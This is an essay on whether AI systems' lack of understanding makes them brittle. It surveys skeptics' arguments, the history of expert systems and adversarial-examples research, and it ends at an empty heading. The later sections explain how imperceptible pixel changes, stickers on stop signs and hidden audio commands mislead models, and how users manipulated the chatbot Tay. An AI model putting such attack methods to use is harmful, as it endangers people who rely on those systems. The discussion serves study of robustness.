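# Does a Lack of Understanding Make AI Brittle? The Prediction and the Evidence

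## What is the argument that AI must fail because it does not understand?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now sort photographs, translate, write computer programs and hold conversations. Many critics say that these systems still do not understand anything, and that they will therefore make things up and break down when conditions change, when someone tries to fool them, or when a problem is new. Here, a skeptic is someone who believes that current AI lacks understanding and expects it to fail for that reason. Skeptics predict that such systems will keep failing on changed, adversarial and new inputs, however large they grow.

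Computer scientists made this complaint in the 1980s about programs quite different from today's AI systems, and some of them proposed machine learning as the solution.

### How a neural network learns

Nearly all the systems in dispute today are neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called weights. Engineers train it to tell cats from dogs by giving it labeled photographs rather than writing rules. They compare each output with the correct label, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the network labels most of the training photographs correctly. A program that had memorized the photographs would do as well, so researchers test the network on photographs they held back. Performing well on cases that were not in the training data is called generalization.

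The held-back photographs usually come from the same pile as the training photographs, and much of the argument depends on this. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020) that the theory behind much of machine learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A network can then do well by interpolating, or filling the gaps between examples it has seen. People and most other animals also extrapolate, adapting what they have learned to different kinds of situations. When the data a system receives differ in kind from its training data, researchers call this distribution shift, and they call the unfamiliar inputs out of distribution.

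A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. Skeptics often stress that a system can find a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers on the test but is not what the test's designers meant to measure. Mitchell's example is SQuAD, in which programs answer questions about a passage of text. Programs soon outscored people on it, while answering questions in general remained hard for machines. The designers of another test, the Winograd schemas, built it to defeat what they called "cheap tricks", but researchers later found subtle regularities in it that statistical models could exploit.

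Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Engineers show the network a stretch of writing, have it guess what comes next, and correct its weights. The text supplies the right answers, so no one has to label it. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions. Since 2024 developers have also released reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its developers added nothing to the training data. The cutoff matters for testing because a model cannot have memorized the answer to a question written later.

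### The argument step by step

Skeptics word the argument in many ways, but most versions come down to this:

1. The system has learned only statistical patterns in its training data.
2. Behaving reliably beyond that data takes an understanding of what the data are about.
3. Patterns are not understanding, so the system will fail beyond its training data.
4. More data or a larger network adds more patterns and still no understanding, so neither will cure the failures.

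The argument depends mainly on the link between reliability and understanding. Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, writes in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that "true generalization requires fully understanding the model/the theory". He compares two robots working out 3 × (5 + 2). Programmers gave one robot a model of arithmetic, with procedures for adding and multiplying any numbers, so it can handle every expression and explain its answer. The other robot learned from examples. Saba likens its memory to a fuzzy lookup table, in which it finds the most similar expression it has seen and answers accordingly. It cannot explain why the result is 21, and Saba argues that it will always fail on expressions unlike those in its training data.

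Saba then extends the point to language. Someone might say, for example, that they visited Barcelona just as it beat Real Madrid and prepared to vote on independence. "Barcelona" here refers to a place, a football team and a body of voters. He reports that every language model he tried took the geographic location to have won the match. Speakers can invent endless sentences of this type, so no training set could cover them, and he concludes that the models will always fail on them. He attributes the failure to the design of neural networks, which he thinks cannot reason with symbols and variables, and says it does not depend on scale.

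The robot example illustrates the argument, but it presupposes the point in dispute, that a trained network is a lookup table. If it is, it will fail on expressions unlike any in the table. But training on many sums might instead leave a network with something closer to a procedure for adding. That is a question about actual networks, which a thought experiment cannot settle. Saba's claim about Barcelona has better support because he tested it on actual models, though a failure by one year's models is weak evidence for the word "always". Other skeptics reach the same conclusion by different arguments. For example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that networks generalize only within the space their training examples cover, and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment about an octopus that imitates messages it cannot understand.

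### Diagnosis and forecast

The argument is that AI systems fail because they do not understand, and that they will go on failing.

Either the diagnosis or the forecast can be right without the other. Suppose a car's vision system misreads road signs in snow only because its training photographs came from California. Then the diagnosis that it fails for lack of understanding is wrong, and the failures stop once somebody collects photographs of snow. Or suppose a system becomes reliable nearly everywhere while philosophers still deny that it understands anything. That would refute the forecast and the claim that reliable behavior needs understanding, but not the claim that the machine understands nothing.

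Checking the forecast is fairly simple in principle, since the tests can be run again on newer systems. The diagnosis is harder to check, because it needs some sign of understanding other than success on those same tests. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the failure that a lack of understanding is supposed to explain is also the only evidence for that lack. Researchers have known about this difficulty for some time. In October 2018 Mitchell and two colleagues gathered thirty people from AI, psychology, philosophy and other fields at the Santa Fe Institute to discuss machine understanding. The participants shared the intuition that AI systems lacked understanding, but found the word too vague to define. Instead, they listed things that accompany understanding in people and animals, such as an early grasp of how objects behave, models of cause and effect, and the ability to monitor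 one's own thinking. One participant thought that anyone who believes understanding is a single general process should have to show it in data on human minds.

Skeptics also differ in how much they forecast. Saba writes "never", while Mitchell, summarizing the workshop, writes only that a lack of understanding "may underlie" the limits of current systems and that researchers were still debating whether more data or more network layers could overcome them. Evidence that refutes Saba could still be consistent with Mitchell's position. A few skeptics have attached dates or particular tasks to their forecasts, which makes those forecasts easier to score.

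### Four predicted failures

The most familiar worry is that AI will fail when conditions change. Researchers call a system brittle when it performs well on familiar inputs but much worse after a small or irrelevant change. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, first published in the New York Times in November 2018, Mitchell (2019) imagines a self-driving car that fails to notice a pedestrian because the light is unusual. She also describes actual failures. Programs that had played a video game at a superhuman level played poorly when someone changed the background color or the paddle's position. When researchers pasted a small elephant into the corner of a living-room picture, vision programs misidentified other objects in the room.

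Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a system get them wrong. A few inconspicuous stickers on a stop sign can make a vision system mistake it for a different sign, while a human driver still recognizes it as a stop sign. Mitchell also describes audio that people hear as background music but that contains a hidden command to a voice assistant.

Saba's example of a new problem is a puzzle in which a player slides numbered tiles around a small square board until they reach a set arrangement. He gave it to GPT-4o and to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He reports that neither solved it and that many of their moves made no sense. He says a child could solve it in a few minutes.

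Hallucination, the last of the four, is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. For example, someone asks a chatbot when the local museum opens on Sundays, and it confidently makes up a time. This failure fits the numbered argument less well than the others because the question may be ordinary. Skeptics argue that a model trained to produce likely text has learned what an answer usually looks like but has no understanding of the museum. Mitchell's 2018 essay does not mention hallucination, which became a standard part of the skeptics' case only after chatbots came into wide use.

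### From expert systems to the barrier of meaning

In the 1980s the leading commercial form of AI was the expert system, a program that applied hundreds of if-then rules that engineers had gathered from specialists in long interviews. Many worked well, and the standard example is Mycin, a medical program from the 1970s. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from around 1986, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat said that Mycin's actual task was to decide which of five kinds of meningitis a patient most likely had, and that it did this better than most experts. He added that if someone asked it for help with a broken bicycle, it would diagnose the bicycle with one of those kinds of meningitis.

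John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had already called expert systems "brittle" in 1983. He meant that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognize their own limitations. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quote the passage at length in *CYC*. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) similarly observed that the typical system relied on canned tactics instead of first principles, and that its rules often came without stated limits on where they applied. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a cliff at its edge. They suggested that a program for skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. They added that people also fall off the edge of their knowledge, but from a broader plateau and more gently.

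Lenat's diagnosis was close to the modern one. He said that an expert system knows nothing about doctors, patients or diseases and merely manipulates symbols according to rules. He gave the example of a rule that if the doctor asks whether the patient has some condition and the patient says yes, then the patient has it. Eventually a patient lies, say about insanity in the family, and the engineers have to add an exception. The exception has nothing to do with medicine. It is needed because the program lacks the knowledge, which any child has, that people sometimes lie.

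Unlike today's skeptics, Lenat predicted that more of the right kind of knowledge would cure brittleness. He started a project called Cyc to type in about half a million common-sense facts by hand, using some 250 person-years of work over a decade. In a much later column for Cognitive World, he wrote that Cyc held 15 million items, and he was still discussing how to break the "brittleness bottleneck". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticized AI since the 1960s, argued that skilled people see what matters in a situation because they have bodies, habits and long experience of similar situations, not because they work from stored facts and rules. In his view, a longer list of facts only gives a program more items whose relevance it must somehow judge.

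John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, concluded from the same failures that programs should learn their own rules. His classifier systems began with random if-then rules, strengthened those that led to rewards, and bred new ones from the successful ones by a process modeled on evolution. In 1986, Holland and his co-authors promised performance without the "brittleness" typical of expert systems (quoted in Bull and Kovacs, *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*). He believed that any system facing "perpetual novelty" has to build an internal model of its surroundings and keep refining it (Forrest and Mitchell, 2016). The full design was hard to get working, and interest in it waned for some years.

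This history complicates Saba's example of the two robots. The robot that he credits with understanding is a hand-built system of explicit rules, and he names McCarthy as its designer, yet McCarthy himself found such systems brittle. Saba could fairly answer that arithmetic has a complete theory, whereas the expert systems relied on rules of thumb. But most of what people want from AI is closer to medicine, which has no complete theory, than to arithmetic.

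Mitchell, who had been Holland's doctoral student, applied the old complaint to learning systems. Her phrase "barrier of meaning" comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever break through it. Some of the examples had hardly changed either. Lenat and Feigenbaum had used "The box is in the pen" to show that a program cannot tell whether "pen" means an enclosure or a writing implement without knowing how big boxes and pens are. Thirty-one years later, Mitchell reported that Google Translate had been given a sentence about a pig in a pen and had translated "pen" as a ballpoint. She blamed a lack of understanding and doubted that deeper networks and larger datasets alone would fix it.

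So critics found the same fault with hand-written rules and learned weights, and gave the same explanation, though the two have very little in common as engineering. A skeptic can take that as a sign that both approaches lack the same thing. But we would also expect this pattern if people simply concluded "it does not understand" whenever a machine made a mistake that no person would make.

In a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell discussed why researchers keep underestimating the problem. One reason is that they believe success at a narrow task is a first step toward general intelligence. Another is that they name programs and tests after human abilities. A network may pass a test of "reading comprehension" without comprehending what it reads in anything like the way a person does. If she is right, a high benchmark score is weak evidence of understanding, and a skeptic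 who makes this argument should explain what stronger evidence would look like.

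## Does a lack of understanding imply failure on new cases?

Whether a system without understanding must fail beyond its training data depends on what "understanding" means. Some philosophers mean an inner grasp of meaning, which might make no difference to behavior. Some linguists mean a connection between words and the things they refer to. Other philosophers mean an ability, such as explaining something and applying the explanation elsewhere.

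### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. To the people outside, the symbols are a story, questions about it and his answers. Eventually nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still does not understand a word of Chinese. He has everything that a computer running the same program has, so he concludes that the computer understands nothing either.

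Some researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system, rule book included, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head, and still understand no Chinese. Philosophers still disagree, but the dispute hardly matters here, because Searle stipulates that the answers are perfect.

Even if Searle is right about every computer, nothing follows about how one will handle stop signs or questions about museum opening hours. A lack of understanding in his sense is compatible with any behavior, so it predicts no failures, and no number of successes could count against it. His later writing makes this even clearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that he came to describe his conclusion in terms of consciousness and "intentionality", the property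 of being about something.

Mark Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, defends Searle's argument and uses it to explain why AI goes wrong. He describes asking Apple's assistant Siri to put a "liter of books" on a shopping list, and says the response showed nothing like his five-year-old daughter's grasp of books and liquids. He also discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught in less than a day to post racist messages. The computer scientist Judea Pearl blames such mistakes on a lack of causal reasoning, but Bishop thinks the deeper problem is that computation cannot understand anything.

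But the man in the room does not understand Chinese either, and he makes no mistakes. If Siri understands nothing, that is true both when it correctly adds a liter of milk and when it mishandles the books, so its lack of understanding cannot explain why it succeeds at one and fails at the other. In one of Bishop's own examples, someone tells a joke in Chinese, and Searle, following the rules, responds appropriately but never finds it funny. His experience differs from that of someone who understands the joke, even though his replies are the same.

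Bishop could add that nobody will ever write such a good rule book. That may be true, but the forecast would then depend on a separate claim about engineering. He does defend one argument with consequences for behavior, from John Lucas and Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true, while a machine bound by the rules cannot. Most logicians think the argument contains a fallacy, though Bishop quotes one who remarked that they disagree about where it is. Even if the argument works, it concerns specially constructed mathematical statements rather than situations like encountering a pedestrian in poor light.

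### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text would never give perfect answers, because a sensitive enough test would expose it. They disagree here with Searle, who starts with a machine whose answers are already perfect.

They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate, usually about the world outside language. Understanding means recovering *i* from *e*. They argue that a language model cannot learn the pairing, however much text it sees, because its training data contain only the expressions.

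In their illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies. One day it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks her. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus cannot help because it does not know what sticks or bears are.

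Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with a prompt in which a man shouts that a bear is chasing him and that he has only sticks, and a survivalist starts to reply. They printed the first five continuations. One advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and another advised placing the sticks over your head. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", and it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

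That last claim was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a much larger model also trained only to predict text. It got every two-digit addition right in OpenAI's test when the prompt included solved examples. It also got about three-quarters of the sums right without solved examples, which Bender and Koller could perhaps argue supply more than bare text.

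Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about the bear, such as backing away slowly and holding up the sticks to look bigger. This is weaker evidence against the theory, because their further training takes them outside Bender and Koller's definition. They were also trained on a great deal of text about bears, which the octopus in the thought experiment lacked.

*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, argues that the scenarios are meant to illustrate the theory, not to diagnose particular systems. If so, the theory is neither supported by GPT-2's wrong sums nor refuted by GPT-3's correct ones.

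Bender and Koller's argument is weakest where it moves from missing meaning to eventual failure. They argue that people always have new things to say, so without meaning, the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes, as Saba did with his robot, that memorizing is the only alternative to understanding. They are less sure when they discuss programs that learn to translate without ever seeing a text paired with its translation. They admit that very accurate programs of this kind would seem to contradict their conclusion, but add that accurate translation may not require understanding. Accepting that second possibility means giving up the link between understanding and performance, at least for translation.

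They also concede that code on the internet includes unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs, and that a suitably equipped learner could get some meaning from those. So real training text is not quite the pure form their argument is about.

### Understanding as an ability

The philosopher Alison Hills holds that someone who understands why something is so can explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, holds that a good explanation shows how things would have gone under other conditions. For example, a pupil who understands why ice floats on water can work out that it will sink in pure alcohol, which is less dense than ice, while a pupil who has only memorized "ice floats" will get this wrong.

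In Bishop's summary, Pearl ranks such questions on a ladder with three rungs. The bottom rung covers associations, such as that people who buy toothpaste often buy floss. The middle rung covers the effects of actions, such as what will happen to my headache if I take an aspirin. The top rung covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Pearl puts nearly all machine learning on the bottom rung.

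If understanding is an ability of this sort, a system that lacks it will fail on new cases, but only because failing on new cases is part of what lacking understanding means. (François Chollet's definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring new skills, also includes handling novelty.) Saying that the system fails because it lacks understanding then explains very little, like saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep.

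An advantage of the ability view is that researchers can test it, for example by asking a model about ice in alcohol. The answers will probably vary by subject, so "AI does not understand" becomes many smaller claims, some true and some false. However, we cannot conclude from a definition that larger models will still lack the ability. A skeptic would also need to explain why networks cannot acquire it, and Gary Marcus has offered an explanation since 1998.

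### The network that could not copy odd numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) describes informally asking adults what 11111 gives if 00010 gives 00010, 00100 gives 00100, and 01110 gives 01110. They all said 11111. He then trained a small neural network to copy ten-digit binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he tested it on ten ones, it copied the first nine digits and changed the last to 0.

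The network could learn to copy, since it mastered the task when Marcus trained it on all 1,024 ten-digit binary patterns. But when trained only on even numbers, it did not learn to copy odd ones. Marcus varied the learning rate, the order of the examples, and the number of units and layers between input and output, but none of these changes helped. Every training example in that case ended in 0, so he called the network's answer a perfectly reasonable induction, though not the one people make.

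Marcus explained the failure with what he called the training space. Each input is a list of features, here the digit in each position. A new input lies inside the training space if each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. An even number held back from training would be inside, but every odd number is outside because no training example had a 1 in the last position. He argued that networks of this type can often generalize inside the space but not outside it.

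The reason lies in the training rule. After each example, the rule changes the weight between an input unit and the next unit by

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the input unit.

The last input was always 0, so the weights leading from it never changed and the network learned nothing about what a 1 there would mean. The rule also adjusts the weights into each output unit using that unit's own error, so what nine units learn about copying does not carry over to the tenth. The tenth unit's target was always 0, so it learned to output 0. More examples of the same type do not help. Marcus says a network with one unit per word could learn "a rose is a rose" for 999 different words and still fail on the thousandth.

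This is a much better argument than the octopus argument because it derives the failure from a mechanism. But it assumes that each feature or word has its own unit in the network, and that training adjusts each weight separately. Changing either assumption can change the result. In *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018), a simple network again failed the even-number puzzle. The paper offers four alternatives, including a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights along the digits, so whatever it learns about copying the fourth digit also applies to the fifth. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) examines a related task, judging whether two letters are the same when neither appeared in training. It proves that a broad class of learning methods, including deep networks, cannot do this if each letter has its own unit. Networks partly succeeded when letters shared units.

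In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman replied to Marcus in 1998 that the failure was real but harmless. He noted that cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the neurons that respond to them, and that Japanese speakers have trouble telling *r* from *l*. He added that infants bring rich experience to an experiment, while a network's only experience is usually the experiment itself. Marcus had partly anticipated this objection by teaching a network to copy all ten digits before teaching it to reverse strings using only even numbers. The network still could not reverse the odd ones.

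Elman thought it was more important to know whether networks could use familiar words in new positions. He trained one on sentences in which "boy" was never the object of a verb. At first its predictions followed the raw counts in the training data. After 10,000 training steps it predicted "boy" as a possible object of "talks to", apparently because "boy" otherwise appeared in the same contexts as "girl" and "Bob".

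Today's language models do not satisfy Marcus's assumptions. They apply the same weights at every position in a text, and they split unfamiliar words into fragments that appear many times in their training data. A made-up word like "blicket" therefore lies inside the training space as he defines it. His proof does not rule out a right answer in such cases, though he left open how well networks generalize inside the space.

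Marcus thinks his theory has held up. He repeated the copying result in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), and in a later newsletter, *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he applied the theory to generative AI and to a driverless car that crashed into an overturned double trailer. But the car's cameras had probably recorded all of the trailer's colors and brightness levels before, and only the combination was new. In 1998 "outside the training space" had an exact meaning, but in the newsletter it means something closer to "very unusual". Networks may well be bad at very unusual things, but the 1998 equations do not show that they must be.

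"Lack of understanding" is also an odd description of the copying failure. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) attributes it to a difference in bias. People notice that the output matches the input and expect this to continue, while the network has no such bias. This bias would not help with recognizing handwritten digits, where the right answer is not a copy of the picture.

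### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes another machine that never fails. Its programmers store every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one party's lines are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. The machine can converse about anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the example, arguing that the machine's way of talking, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

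If Block is right, perfect behavior without understanding is logically possible, but nobody could build his machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of 20 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are gibberish, so Block supposes that perhaps 10¹⁵ make sense and that an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and for that purpose he is right. He also suggests making the machine smaller, for example by restricting the test to the 850 words of Basic English, but that leaves more than 10⁵⁸ strings of 20 words.

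No physical system can store an answer to every question, even if such a list is logically possible. A system that answers arbitrary new questions well must therefore work the answers out from something far smaller. It might still be a fuzzy lookup table of the type Saba described, which would do well close to its stored examples and get worse further away. To find out whether a given network is like that, researchers have to test its behavior or look for evidence inside the model.

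Daniel Dennett called skill of this kind "competence without comprehension". Termites build ventilated mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound, and a calculator adds without knowing what numbers are. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences, so a system can do some things well without first having comprehension.

Some competence without understanding is rigid, but reliable behavior on new cases doesn't always require understanding. The immune system makes antibodies against synthetic chemicals that never existed in nature, and nobody thinks it understands chemistry. A skeptic can still say that understanding is required for language or driving, where cases vary much more, but would have to argue for that.

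### From failure back to understanding

Skeptics often reason in the other direction, from a model's failure to its lack of understanding. Failure can be evidence that a model lacks understanding without proving it, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. The new odds that the model lacks understanding equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of two probabilities: the probability of the failure if the model lacks understanding, and the probability of the failure if it understands.

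Suppose, for illustration, that a system without understanding fails a certain question with probability 0.9, and a system with understanding fails it with probability 0.3. If the odds that a system understands start out even, one failure moves them to 3 to 1 against understanding (0.9/0.3). One success would instead move them to 7 to 1 in favor, because a system succeeds with probability 0.7 if it understands and 0.1 if it doesn't. With these numbers, a success is stronger evidence for understanding than a failure is against it.

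How much an answer changes the odds depends on the question. If 80% of people who understand the subject get a trick question wrong, a failure moves even odds only to 9 to 8 against understanding. If the question and its answer were in the training data, a system without understanding would probably succeed too, so success would be only weak evidence of understanding. In Searle's sense of "understanding", each answer is equally likely whether or not the system understands, so no answer changes the odds.

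Who picks the examples also matters. Suppose a critic tries 20 separate questions and publishes one that the system got wrong. With the numbers above, a system that understands would fail at least one of the 20 with probability 1 − 0.7²⁰, or more than 99.9%. The published failure is therefore almost no evidence of a lack of understanding, because the critic would almost certainly have found one even if the system understood. The same problem arises when a company tries 20 questions and publishes its best success, since a system without understanding would get at least one right about 88% of the time.

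## Do adversarial examples show that a network does not understand what it sees?

The altered stop sign in Mitchell's essay comes from a line of research that began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a network labeled correctly and had a computer search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried. In one randomly chosen set of photographs, the network AlexNet labeled every altered copy "ostrich", although people could hardly see the changes.

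Random noise does far less damage than these alterations. A small network misread every altered image of a handwritten digit, but it still read about half the digits correctly under random noise about 16 times as strong, which left them barely legible to people. The alterations also carried over between networks. Images altered so that one small network would misread them were misread by a smaller one 20% of the time, while random noise about one and a half times as strong never caused an error. Some alterations carried over even to networks trained on separate images, so the cause could not be a quirk of one network's weights.

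In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda by an amount too small to see, and the network GoogLeNet labeled it a gibbon (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014).

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the explanation was mostly arithmetic. A unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If *x* is the list of inputs, *w* the list of weights and *η* the change to the inputs, the unit receives

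*w* · (*x* + *η*) = *w* · *x* + *w* · *η*.

Suppose no input may change by more than a small amount *ε*. The sum grows most if every input with a positive weight goes up by *ε* and every input with a negative weight goes down by *ε*. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the sum grows by *ε* × *m* × *n*.

GoogLeNet takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers. In the panda picture *ε* was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If the average weight is 0.01, the shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Random noise is mostly harmless compared with such a coordinated change because, if the same changes had gone up or down at random, most would have canceled out and the typical shift would have been only about 0.03 (0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528).

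A deep network computes more than a single sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers design networks to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. That part of the explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are unusually non-linear in the directions that produce adversarial examples. So the arithmetic explains why simple linear classifiers are vulnerable, but only part of why deep networks are.

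Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear formula to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of altered ones. Nobody thinks this formula understands digits, but its errors can be explained without mentioning understanding. The formula adds up many small pieces of evidence, and any system that does this is exposed to the same problem unless something in its design or training prevents it.

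### A Potemkin village or real patterns?

Goodfellow and colleagues also stated the skeptical reading. They wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores do not learn the concepts that determine the right label, but build a "Potemkin village", a false front that works only on the usual inputs. The argument is that a panda remains a panda after a change nobody can see, so if the label changes, the network must have been responding to something other than the panda.

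Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, agreed that networks respond to something else, but denied that it is fake. Take a task with two classes, with *y* = +1 for dogs and *y* = −1 for cats. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0,

where E means the average over all images. In other words, the number tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. A feature is robust if it remains useful after an opponent has made the worst permitted change *δ* to each image:

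E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small change to the image can reverse what it predicts. An animal's ear shape might be robust, while a faint texture in its fur might be just as predictive but easy to reverse. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both, because it rewards only correct labels.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each photograph so that an ordinary network would put it in a randomly chosen class, then relabeled it with that class. To a person, the photographs looked mislabeled, such as a dog labeled "ship". They trained a new network on only these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing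 and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

They also ran a harsher version in which they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes from these pictures would label real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%. The invisible alterations therefore carried information about ordinary photographs, and the network could learn from it even when the visible shapes in its training pictures didn't match the labels.

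The computer scientist Eric Wallace objected that the second network might be copying the first, which had learned from correct labels and had determined which alteration went with which class. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that information had passed from the first network to the second, but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried it. The reply is sound, at least for the harsher version of the experiment, where the visible features all pointed to the wrong labels.

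Ilyas and colleagues noted that their result has limits. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", alterations that exploit blind spots in one network's weights and involve no useful feature. The hidden features may also be less alien than they sound. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

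Ilyas and colleagues therefore undermine the idea of a false front, but a skeptic has a better argument. On Woodward's account, someone who understands what makes an animal a cat knows what would happen if things were different, including that changing a faint texture would not turn a cat into a dog. A network that relies on the texture gets this wrong. Still, it was trained only to label ordinary photographs correctly, so the mistake may reflect its training rather than an inability to learn what makes an animal a cat.

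### Signal, noise or artifact

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks why we are so sure that the ears are the right thing to look at. He compares the question to a puzzle from Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet we expect future emeralds to be green, and Goodman found no logical reason for the preference. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution had shaped people to notice the properties worth tracking. A network has no such history, and it may pick up real patterns that people miss, much as some birds with a fourth type of color receptor see contrasts in plumage that most of us can't.

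Buckner suggests that some non-robust features are artifacts, which are patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. In the Doppler effect, for example, the pitch of a train's horn drops as the train passes, even though the horn does not change. This misleads a naive listener, but weather forecasters use the same effect to measure how fast a storm is moving. An artifact can therefore be both misleading and useful for prediction, and Buckner argues that we cannot tell which features to trust until we know where they come from. If he is right, mislabeling an altered image of a panda is not enough to show what a network has learned.

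### Do the same alterations affect people?

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, then showed the pictures to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second. The changes were visible, shifting brightness by up to 40 steps on a 255-step scale. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. As a control, the researchers added each alteration upside down, which reduced accuracy less. When a picture showed neither animal, the alteration influenced whether people answered "cat" or "dog".

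Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and number of participants, possibly from the same data. They found 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with the upside-down control. They then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. Participants saw two altered copies of one picture, say, an omelet, and chose the one that looked more like a given target, such as a cat. With changes of 2 steps out of 255, participants picked the copy altered toward that target 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used to make the alterations picked it 85.3% of the time.

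So people are sensitive to some of the same patterns, but only slightly. Participants also made few mistakes when asked directly what a picture showed. Other studies differ on how closely people and machines agree. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can often guess which label a machine will give an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) found that agreement between people and machines fell nearly to chance when the experiments controlled for the choice of images and the available answers.

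However, researchers can calculate which change to an image is most likely to make a network misclassify it, because they have the network's weights. Nobody can do this for a brain, so we do not know how well people would recognize images altered specifically to fool them.

### How much has resistance improved?

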